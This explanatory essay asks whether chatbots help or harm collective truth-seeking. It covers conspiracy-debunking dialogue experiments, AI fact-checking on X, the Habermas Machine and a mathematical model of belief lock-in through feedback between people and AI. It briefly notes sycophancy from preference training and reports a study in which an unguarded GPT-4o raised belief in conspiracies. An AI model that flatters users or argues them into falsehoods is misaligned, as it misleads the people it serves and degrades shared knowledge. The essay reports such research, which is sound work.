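# Does interaction with AI systems improve or degrade collective truth-seeking?

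## What collective truth-seeking is and how AI takes part in it

Collective truth-seeking is how a group, such as a jury, a scientific field or a country's electorate, forms, checks and corrects its beliefs. No one has the time or ability to master every subject, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, so everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now supply some of that testimony. They learned mostly from text that people wrote, and what people write now can be used to train later models. Researchers disagree about whether this exchange brings groups closer to the truth or entrenches their errors.

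### Four measures, and what each one misses

The obvious first measure of a group's truth-seeking is accuracy. For plain beliefs, this is the share that are true. For probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Neither measure accounts for which claims the group holds, so a group can raise its accuracy by sticking to safe, trivial claims. Marchal and colleagues count both acquiring information and avoiding error as epistemic goals (goals to do with knowledge and truth), and the two conflict because someone can avoid all error by believing nothing. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answers, which are often unavailable for the most contested questions.

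A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence are true. Calibration does not measure how informative their beliefs are. Suppose the answer to half the questions on a yes-or-no quiz is yes. A contestant who puts the chance of "yes" at 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but his answers give no information about any particular question. Another contestant picks an answer each time with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. She is equally well calibrated, but her answers are far more useful. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, reflect this difference (0.25 for him, 0.16 for her).

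Measures of variety of views count, with varying refinement, the distinct claims, topics or viewpoints in a population. Variety has no direct connection with truth. When physicians gave up the theory that bad air causes cholera, medicine became more accurate even though it had one fewer viewpoint. Variety is still worth tracking because a group can hardly switch to a better answer if nobody in it holds or remembers that answer.

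The last of the four measures is the ability to correct errors, meaning how quickly and reliably a group drops a false belief once contrary evidence arrives. The extreme failure is lock-in, where a population holds a belief so confidently that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. It is also necessary to measure how often the group drops true beliefs under the same pressure, because a population that gave way to every challenge would abandon its true beliefs along with its false ones. Error correction is the hardest of the four to observe because a survey on a single day cannot show how beliefs change.

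Researchers sometimes measure agreement instead of accuracy, because they can do so without knowing the right answer. But two groups that come to agree may both be wrong. People's own sense of being well informed is a similarly weak measure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults, found that about three in ten say chatbots help to keep them informed and 5% say chatbots hurt. These answers reflect impressions, which can vary with things other than knowledge. After the Democrats' large gains in the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that they understood the results well and had found it easy to tell what was true, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026). Democrats may simply have paid more attention, but the survey did not test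 what either group knew.

### Conversation, aggregation and retraining

AI takes part most visibly by talking with individuals. A model stores a great deal of information about the world during pre-training, when developers adjust it until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. With retrieval, the system also searches the web when asked a question and writes its answer from the pages it finds.

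People use chatbots for more than looking things up. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a source is. This last group uses chatbots to check other sources as well as to get information. Whether this helps correct errors depends on whether the chatbot's errors differ from those of the source it is assessing.

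AI also combines many people's beliefs into one answer. A system that does this and gives the answer back to the same people is an AI aggregator, and a chatbot is a loose example of one. Pre-training blends the writing of millions of people. No step in it counts heads, though. A claim that appears often in the text will tend to carry more weight, so people who write a lot, or whose words others copy, count for more than people who stay silent. Developers also filter the text, and their judgement enters the blend too. Then comes training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and developers push the model towards the kind that people like. This brings in a different crowd with a different question, since an answer that people prefer may or may not be an accurate one. (One possible result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence.)

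AI systems that retrieve sources also aggregate information in a more literal way, as when a search engine places an AI summary of several web pages above its list of links. News sites have begun to offer similar summaries. Simon reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week.

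The remaining route is retraining, in which developers build new models from text and preferences that earlier models have already influenced. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this feedback loop mainly for recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or driving routes. Users' choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training.

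They recount a simulation by Ensign and colleagues that shows how such a loop can go wrong without any false data. A program predicts crime by district, and each day officers go where it predicts the most. The officers discover crimes there partly because they are looking there, and their reports go back into the program, which sends them to the same districts again. In the long run, this skewed sampling made the simulated distribution of crime stop resembling the historical record. Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting the sampling by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as crimes discovered there enter the data.

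For chatbots, the feedback loop runs through published text and people's ratings of answers. People publish text that a chatbot wrote or influenced, and later models may learn from it. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. People also rate chatbot answers, and earlier answers may have shaped their preferences. Retrieval can make this loop faster, because a system can find and repeat a page that someone wrote with a chatbot's help the day before, without being retrained.

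It is much less clear how strong the loop is in practice. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data typically record what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models. Their complaint is about recommender systems, but it seems to apply at least as much to chatbots, whose conversations are mostly private.

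### How each person can gain while the group loses

A chatbot can make each of its users more accurate without making them more accurate as a group, because a group's accuracy also depends on whether its members' errors are independent. The French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem in 1785, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, about an odd number of people voting on a yes-or-no question. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

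Take 101 people who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. Write C(101, k) for the number of ways to pick k people out of 101, and add up the following term for every k from 51 to 101:

C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k)

The total is about 0.98. A crowd of people who are individually not much better than a coin is right 98% of the time.

If everyone in the group instead adopts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the group's falls from 98% to 80%, because 101 copies of one answer carry no more information than the answer itself. The group also does worse on the other measures. It loses its variety of answers and the dissenting minority who might have started a correction. Anyone who mistook the unanimous vote for 101 independent judgements would be almost certain of an answer that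 has a one-in-five chance of being false.

Full adoption is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that on any question each person copies the AI with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time.

| Chance that a person copies the AI | Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% |
| 25% | 65% | 83% |
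| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Most of the loss in the group's accuracy occurs at low rates of copying. When the AI is wrong, a person gets the right answer only by not copying it and then judging correctly. The chance of doing both falls below one half once the chance of copying passes one in six, and the group then usually can't outvote the AI's mistakes. When people copy the AI half the time, the group already does no better than the AI alone.

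If the 101 people settle on their own answers first, and the group then adds the AI's answer as one more vote, the AI can only help. The best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, so the AI's vote here counts as much as about 3.4 people's votes. With these weights, the majority's accuracy rises from 97.9% to about 98.4%. The same AI therefore slightly improves the group's accuracy or badly harms it, depending on whether its answer is added to people's own judgements or replaces them.

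A fair objection is that the 98% starting point overstates how accurate groups were before chatbots. Of the three assumptions behind it, equal competence matters least, because the result holds for a mix of abilities if the average stays clearly above one half. Allowing more than two answers complicates the arithmetic but doesn't change the conclusion much. Real groups do violate the independence assumption, because people read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends. Suppose the 101 people took their answers from five newspapers with equal readerships, each right 60% of the time independently of the others. The majority would be right only 68% of the time, and switching to the 80% AI would make both the individuals and the group more accurate. It would take 17 independent sources of that quality to match the AI. Much of the disagreement about AI and collective belief is about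 how independent people were before AI and how much of that independence they give up by using it.

Navigation services can similarly suggest routes that make sense for each driver but clog a road by sending too many drivers down it. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues in which such services could increase travel time and carbon emissions once the share of drivers using them crossed a threshold. The parallel with the jury example is loose, because the problem here is congestion rather than shared error, but in both cases testing one user at a time would not have revealed the problem.

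### How many people get information from AI

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a December report on a press briefing by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. It had 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million by October 2025, according to OpenAI disclosures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). These figures cover every kind of use, including recipes and computer code, so they give only an upper limit on the number of people who use ChatGPT for information.

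*Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (Gottfried et al., Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, including 66% of those under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. About four in ten of all adults used them to search for information, and 13% used them for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results, so at least one adult in ten sees AI answers without using a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI for getting information more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 24%, across six countries including the United States.

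Far fewer people use chatbots for news and politics. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, and that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that in October 2026, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the coming elections. Of those users, 71% used chatbots to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. After the elections, Pew found that 1% of adults had relied mainly on chatbots for the results, compared with 29% who had relied on television.

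On current news, then, most people are far from the wholesale copying in the 101-person example. They may be closer to it on everyday factual questions, but the number of users can't settle that, because it doesn't show how often people accept the answer as it stands. The Reuters Institute data give a hint of how often they do. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of respondents say they always or often click through to the original source, which is somewhat under half of the chatbot users.

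There are four competing views of how AI will affect collective truth-seeking. Some people think that chatbots show users evidence they would not otherwise have seen, and that the resulting corrections improve what a population believes. Others fear a feedback loop in which AI repeats people's own beliefs to them as if they were new evidence, so that confidence grows and errors persist. A third group worries about knowledge collapse, in which a community loses shared knowledge because people who can get answers from an AI stop producing the knowledge those answers draw on. Finally, some researchers think that AI has no fixed tendency either way, and that its effect depends on how developers train and update it.

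## The case that conversation with AI improves shared beliefs

People who expect AI to improve collective truth-seeking argue that someone with a false belief usually has particular reasons for it, and that hardly anyone they know has both the knowledge and the patience to answer those reasons. A chatbot can address them one at a time, at any hour and at almost no cost. On this view, people often seem stubborn only because they have never heard a good answer. Optimists add that an AI can look for wording that both sides of a dispute accept and ask questions that lead people to examine their own reasoning.

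The argument that conversation with AI improves shared beliefs is mostly about error correction. If false beliefs persist because nobody answers the reasons people have for them, then easy access to patient answers should help groups drop those beliefs sooner.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The main evidence concerns conspiracy theories, which psychologists often treat as the standard example of resistance to evidence. The usual explanation is that these theories meet psychological needs, such as certainty or feeling unique, so believers don't want to give them up. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposes another explanation. Believers often know enough about their theory to out-argue a sceptic, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence. A stock rebuttal therefore misses many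 of a particular believer's reasons, whereas a language model can reply to them directly.

To test this, the researchers asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to talk with the model about either the theory or something unrelated. For conversations about the theory, they gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, they rated the statement again.

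In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the first group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the second. Average belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups 10 days and two months later. About 14% of participants didn't complete follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A second, larger study found an effect of 12.3 points.

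The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, and the confidence interval nearly reached zero. It was larger, at 10 to 12 points, for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and about COVID-19. In the first study, participants' belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points on average, whether or not they had discussed those theories.

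These figures come from the original article, which contained errors. *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the editors investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the article and the analysis code applied different rules for screening participants, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the team released corrected data under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and they still show that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students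 reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The effect therefore looks secure, although its size may differ a little from the original estimates.

A 20% fall still leaves most participants believing the theory, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He also thinks the needs that drew people to the theory remain. But a partial fall can still improve accuracy on a measure like the Brier score. If the ratings are probabilities and the theory is false, someone who moves from 80% to 64% confidence improves their score from 0.64 to 0.41. They still believe the theory, but less confidently, and may be easier to persuade again.

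### What makes the dialogues work

People who talk to an AI seem to change their minds because of what it says, rather than because they see a machine as impartial or feel no embarrassment in admitting doubt to it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases, and the label made no detectable difference to how much beliefs changed. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points. Belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by only 5, so the method may be weaker outside the area where researchers have mostly tested it.

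In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants and found that most versions still reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. People can misjudge why they changed their minds, but these accounts fit the experimental results.

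Trust in the messenger still seems to matter sometimes. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 theories. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much among people who thought their partner was human. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI. The second group saw their partner as more neutral, which seemed to account for much of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier experiments, especially about health. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also suggests that trust matters. So does one of Rand's unpublished experiments, which he described in an interview carried by To Vima. In it, a condescending chatbot was somewhat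 less effective, but only when people knew it was an AI. If wariness keeps growing, the same evidence from the same kind of system may persuade fewer people.

Most well-known conspiracy theories have been around for years, so a model can draw on many existing rebuttals. Theories about recent events are a harder test. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on such theories, one in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the other shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Across both, 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about these events talked with a chatbot about their theory, read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information, or talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs.

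The conversation about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the chat about pets, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. Because the fact sheet also offered evidence, this second comparison is probably the best support for the optimists' claim that tailored answers are what people lack. When investigators had established little, the chatbot warned more about the danger of jumping to conclusions, so it offered a lesson in calibration as well as a correction. It is less clear whether that lesson carries over to new events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the chatbot about the first had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from the public. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

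In all these experiments, researchers told the model which way to argue. It can also argue the other way. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that GPT-4o without its guardrails increased people's belief in conspiracies about as much as it reduced it.

### Fact-checking in public

A private conversation with AI helps only people who agree to have it. Researchers who ran the Trump and Kirk experiments see this as the main difficulty. Fact-checking on social platforms could reach people who would never use a chatbot to question their own views. On X, users can ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, to check a post, and everyone who reads the thread can see the reply. AI can also draft Community Notes, which are short corrections that X displays under a post when contributors who usually disagree rate them as helpful.

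When AI drafts a Community Note, human raters still judge it independently, much as the 101 voters in the earlier example kept their own votes and added the AI's. Grok's replies reach readers without that filter. A single reply can correct thousands of people at once or mislead them all in the same direction, so a public check has to be more reliable than a private conversation to do the same good.

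Audits give some idea of how far chatbots fall short. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports a study by Tiller and colleagues, who asked five chatbots, including Grok, health questions in February 2025. Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers at least somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly so, and Grok gave more of the highly problematic answers than chance would predict. Across all five chatbots, answers were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The study deliberately used questions that attract misinformation. Its models are also old now, so current systems may well do better.

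Consistency matters too, since different users will ask about the same post. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims true or false. It was right about 80% of the time, which is 60% of the way from guessing (50%) to a perfect score. They also asked about each claim ten times in identical words, and for several claims ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Two people who asked about such a claim on a social platform could easily get opposite verdicts, apparently from the same authority.

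Both audits measured answers to questions that researchers had chosen. Neither compared fact-checks on X with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers or tested what readers believed afterwards, so they don't show whether public checking improves a population's beliefs.

### Finding common ground in a group

The optimists' case also covers groups that need to settle on a shared position. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how communication leads to mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

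1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. Another model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, judging by that member's written opinion. These predictions give a ranking of the drafts for every member.
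4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the best drafts go to the group.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft and rank a new set of statements.
6. The members rank the new statements and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both language models began as ordinary text predictors. The researchers trained one to draft statements by showing it examples that earlier participants had rated highly, and trained the other to predict agreement from participants' rankings.

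The voting rule in the fourth step can be the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. (When the results form a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method weighs the strength of the majorities.) Suppose two people in a group of five prefer draft A, then C, then B. Two others prefer B, then C, then A, and the last person prefers C, then A, then B. If only first choices counted, A and B would tie with two votes each and C would come last. But C beats both A and B by three to two, so C, the compromise, wins. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the final statements.

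Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, who took minutes to write a statement, compared with seconds for the machine. A round of criticism raised approval further, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. The researchers replicated the main findings in a demographically representative UK sample.

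These results measure agreement and fairness, not accuracy. The machine, an AI aggregator, selects for predicted agreement, and no step in the procedure checks facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that crime has doubled, a statement that repeats the error will probably do better than one that corrects it. Fair weighting doesn't help, since it gives each error influence in proportion to the number of people who believe it. Accuracy matters less on some questions, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, which is partly about values and may have no correct answer. The process could also improve accuracy indirectly, if a majority reads a minority's reasons and finds them convincing.

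Tessler and colleagues see the promise of AI mediation mainly in its scale. They take up a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want to include as many people as possible, count them equally, and have them think carefully, but existing methods achieve at most two of these. For instance, a mass vote includes everyone and counts them equally but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates but can't include many people. An AI that reads thousands of opinions cheaply might ease the conflict. Tessler and colleagues caution that the experiments involved small groups, and they want designers to build fairness into each part of such a system and keep monitoring whether it behaves as intended. They mention that AI mediation could also help participants find trustworthy information, the addition that would bear most directly on truth.

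### Asking questions instead of steering

In the conspiracy dialogues and the Habermas Machine, an AI writes the arguments or statements that people then judge. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks AI should mostly play a different role. He starts from a dilemma. Modern life presents more choices than people can handle well, so anyone who refuses AI's help may become ineffective, particularly when competing with people who accept it. But people who let AI frame their choices may end up following priorities that are not their own, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

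AI could gently steer people towards what is good for them. Koralus compares this to nudging, which changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that they are inevitable, since every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that many choices come out much the same however they are worded, that some framing effects fade with experience, and that a frame nobody designed differs from one an official built to produce a result. He compares undesigned frames to the layouts of old cities, many of which grew without a planner.

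He thinks steering is far more dangerous when AI does it to a whole population. In his account, human truth-seeking depends on decentralised learning, in which many people form their own judgements and adapt them as circumstances change. A system that guided everyone towards the same conclusions would interfere with that learning, even if the guidance were well meant. The jury arithmetic supports him, because everyone would share the system's mistakes. He proposes instead that AI follow the model of Socrates, asking questions that open up an inquiry and keep its complexity manageable, while users reach their own judgements.

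One objection is that questions also steer people. Someone decides which assumptions the AI will probe, and a million users who face the same questions may well reach the same conclusions. Koralus's distinction between asking about a belief without a preferred outcome and asking in order to change it partly answers this objection. Whether developers can build a system that keeps to that distinction is a practical question.

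Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, built something close to such a questioner and tested it in a randomised experiment. They recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to spell out their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and not press participants to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The final sample was 1,173 people in 391 groups of three.

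Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher in the chatbot groups than in the video groups, and 0.27 higher than in the written-reflection groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of video groups. The gain came mainly from groups whose members disagreed about the policy. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents, and tended to change their opinions during the reflection rather than the discussion.

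"Quality" here meant things like giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to reach consensus. A group can do all of these and still reach a false conclusion, although giving reasons exposes errors that someone else might catch. The scoring may also have been biased towards habits that the reflections encouraged, because Google's Gemma 4 model both ran the reflections and graded the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its grades against those of another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

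A more basic limit of asking questions is that it doesn't give people facts they lack. The chatbot in this experiment could not search the web, and it told people who asked for facts to look them up. That suits a policy dispute between people who have just read the same briefing. But someone whose theory depends on misreading an engineering report probably needs the correct reading, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that supplying such evidence is what changes minds.

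### Individuals over weeks, groups over years

Collective truth-seeking happens in groups and over years, but most of this evidence concerns individuals, and none of the follow-ups ran for longer than about two months. The optimists' best reply is that the effect of the dialogues lasted long enough for participants to have gone back to their usual friends and media, so it may last much longer. But nobody in these experiments tracked whether participants passed the corrections on to others, or whether their friends eventually talked them back into the theory.

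The number of people who have these conversations also limits the effect on a population. If one believer in ten has one and their belief falls by 15 points, average belief among all believers falls by only 1.5 points. The real figure could be lower still, because Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, and people who distrust it are presumably the least likely to start such a conversation in everyday life, where they aren't paid to take part as they can be in an experiment.

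Whether a group loses independent judgement when an AI persuades its members depends on the subject. Conspiracy believers often draw on the same few videos and websites, so their errors are already far from independent, and little independence is lost when one widely used AI corrects them. But where people have each worked on a problem separately, such as the doctors in a country's hospitals, the same AI, just as patient and persuasive, could replace many independent judgements with a single one.

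## The case that feedback between people and AI entrenches errors

The conspiracy experiments measured how an AI changed people's beliefs, but not how those beliefs then affected the AI. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people's influence on the AI matters most in the long run. In their view, the resulting feedback loop makes people more confident in both true and false beliefs, and will eventually lock a population into false ones.

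In this account, honest people who weigh evidence exactly as probability theory requires can still go wrong because they make one false assumption, that the AI is a source independent of themselves.

### A model of double counting

Qiu and colleagues turn the argument into a mathematical model. It has N agents (one AI and N−1 users) who all try to estimate the same unknown number, μ, such as the boiling point of a liquid.

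1. In every round, each agent measures μ with a random error. The errors are independent, average out at zero and have variance σ². An agent's private estimate after t rounds is the average of its own t measurements. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and serves as the measure of confidence, is p = t/σ². Private confidence therefore grows in a straight line.
2. Agents also hear from each other. Each one combines its private estimate with what it hears into an aggregate belief, weighting every source by its precision. The precision of the aggregate belief, q, is the sum of those weights. Agents see each other's aggregate beliefs but never the private measurements behind them.
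3. A table of numbers, the trust matrix W, sets how much each agent discounts each of the others. An entry of 0 means that an agent ignores the other's belief, 0.5 that it counts the belief at half its stated precision, and 1 that it trusts the other as much as itself. Entries can also exceed 1.
4. In the version with people and an AI, the AI gives every user the same trust, λ1, and every user gives the AI the same trust, λ2. Users ignore each other.

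Confidence then changes from one round to the next as follows:

q of a user, next round = p + λ2 × (q of the AI, this round)

q of the AI, next round = p + λ1 × (N−1) × (q of a user, this round)

Feedback between people and AI can entrench errors by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a user measures 80 degrees, and the AI, which has no measurement of its own yet, adopts her figure. When she asks the AI, it answers 80. If she treats this as a second measurement, she becomes twice as confident as her evidence warrants, and the AI then learns from her doubled confidence. Developers can make the same mistake when they train AI on human preferences. Qiu and colleagues point out that this training treats people's ratings as an independent source of truth, although earlier models may have influenced the raters.

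### The threshold

Confidence takes two rounds to travel from the AI to the users and back. On each such trip it is multiplied by (N−1)λ1λ2, where N−1 is the number of users, λ1 is the AI's trust in each user and λ2 is each user's trust in the AI. If the product is below 1, each echo is fainter than the last. Above 1, each echo is louder, and the population locks in. The threshold is therefore

(N−1)λ1λ2 = 1

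The square root of the product gives the growth per round. (For an arbitrary network, the corresponding quantity is the spectral radius of W, the factor by which confidence passed around the network eventually grows each round.) With 100 users and one AI, so that N = 101, small differences in trust decide the outcome:

| Trust in each direction (λ1 = λ2) | (N−1)λ1λ2 | Growth per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
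| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Beliefs converge on the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | Beliefs converge on the truth, with too much confidence |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.2 | Beliefs lock in away from the truth |

At a trust of 0.12, confidence from the loop grows about 9,100-fold in 50 rounds, while the private evidence grows about 50-fold, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. Each round's measurements get roughly 1/1.2 of the weight of the previous round's, so the first ten rounds supply about 84% of the weight in the final belief, however long people keep measuring. Later measurements therefore never average out the errors in the early ones.

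Double counting also happens at a trust of 0.09, but it does little harm there. In the long run, each user claims about 5.7 times the precision that their own measurements justify, while the real precision of their estimate is about 22 times that level because it also draws on everyone else's measurements. Users discount what the AI says so heavily that, despite the double counting, they are if anything too cautious.

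The paper's first version has a notation error in the theorem. It says that above the threshold the private mean, μ̂, never converges on the true value, μ. But the private mean is the average of an agent's own measurements, unaffected by anyone else's opinion, so it always converges on μ. The theorem should refer to the aggregate belief, ν̂, as the proof does. The theorem is false as printed, but the result Qiu and colleagues intended still holds.

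### How wrong a locked-in belief is

In this theorem, calling the final belief "false" means only that it has no chance of being exactly right, so it can still be very nearly right. In the example with a trust of 0.12, the first few rounds already pool hundreds of measurements, whose independent errors mostly cancel. The final belief typically misses μ by only about 4% of the typical error in a single measurement. Taken literally, the model describes a population with unlimited confidence in an excellent estimate. Such a population is terribly calibrated, but its belief is far closer to the truth than geocentrism, which Qiu and colleagues give as an example of a false belief that a population might converge on.

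The danger is much greater if the early errors are shared. Suppose everyone's thermometer reads 10 degrees too high for the first ten rounds and is then repaired. A person who relied only on their own measurements would be 0.1 degrees off after 1,000 rounds. Inside the loop, the group's belief would stay about 8.4 degrees too high permanently. Geocentrism was an error of this kind, since the Earth feels still to everyone. The loop therefore seems most dangerous for misconceptions that were already common when it started.

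### How much trust lock-in takes

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to meet it. Such low trust is enough because the AI adds up the users' input. With a trust of 0.1 in each of 100 users, it ends up about ten times as confident as the average user.

If the AI instead merely averages its users, its trust in each one is λ1 = 1/(N−1), so N drops out of the formula and lock-in requires λ2 > 1, meaning that users trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Much of the risk of lock-in therefore depends on whether a model becomes more confident of a claim as more people repeat it. It probably does to some extent, since claims that appear often in the training text tend to carry more weight, but nothing suggests that its confidence grows in proportion to the number of people. Qiu and colleagues accept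 in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

Whether people trust an AI more than themselves surely depends on the subject. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models how AI credibility labels affect the spread of information online. It includes an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time and people's own judgement was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet participants' choices implied that they gave the AI less weight than their own judgement. In the simulations that build on this experiment, too much trust in a poor AI can make the crowd less accurate than it would be with no AI, whereas distrust of a good one only wastes information.

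The model also leaves out conversation between users. Adding it would make lock-in more likely, because any added trust is another way to double count evidence. Even without an AI, the model implies that a village of 100 people would lock in if each gave every neighbour a trust of more than about 0.01. I think this is the theorem's most awkward consequence, since human communities talk constantly and still correct many of their errors.

 

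Some of the difference must come from things the model omits. Friends exchange reasons as well as conclusions, and people often know when two of their friends have read the same newspaper. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes two relevant results from economics. First, people who naively average what they hear double count the best-connected sources, and no source is better connected than an AI that talks to everyone. Second, even fully rational people can fall into an information cascade, in which they follow those who went before them and their private information stops reaching anyone else. The resulting consensus is confident, but a little public evidence may overturn it, whereas the consensus in the lock-in model becomes harder to overturn every round.

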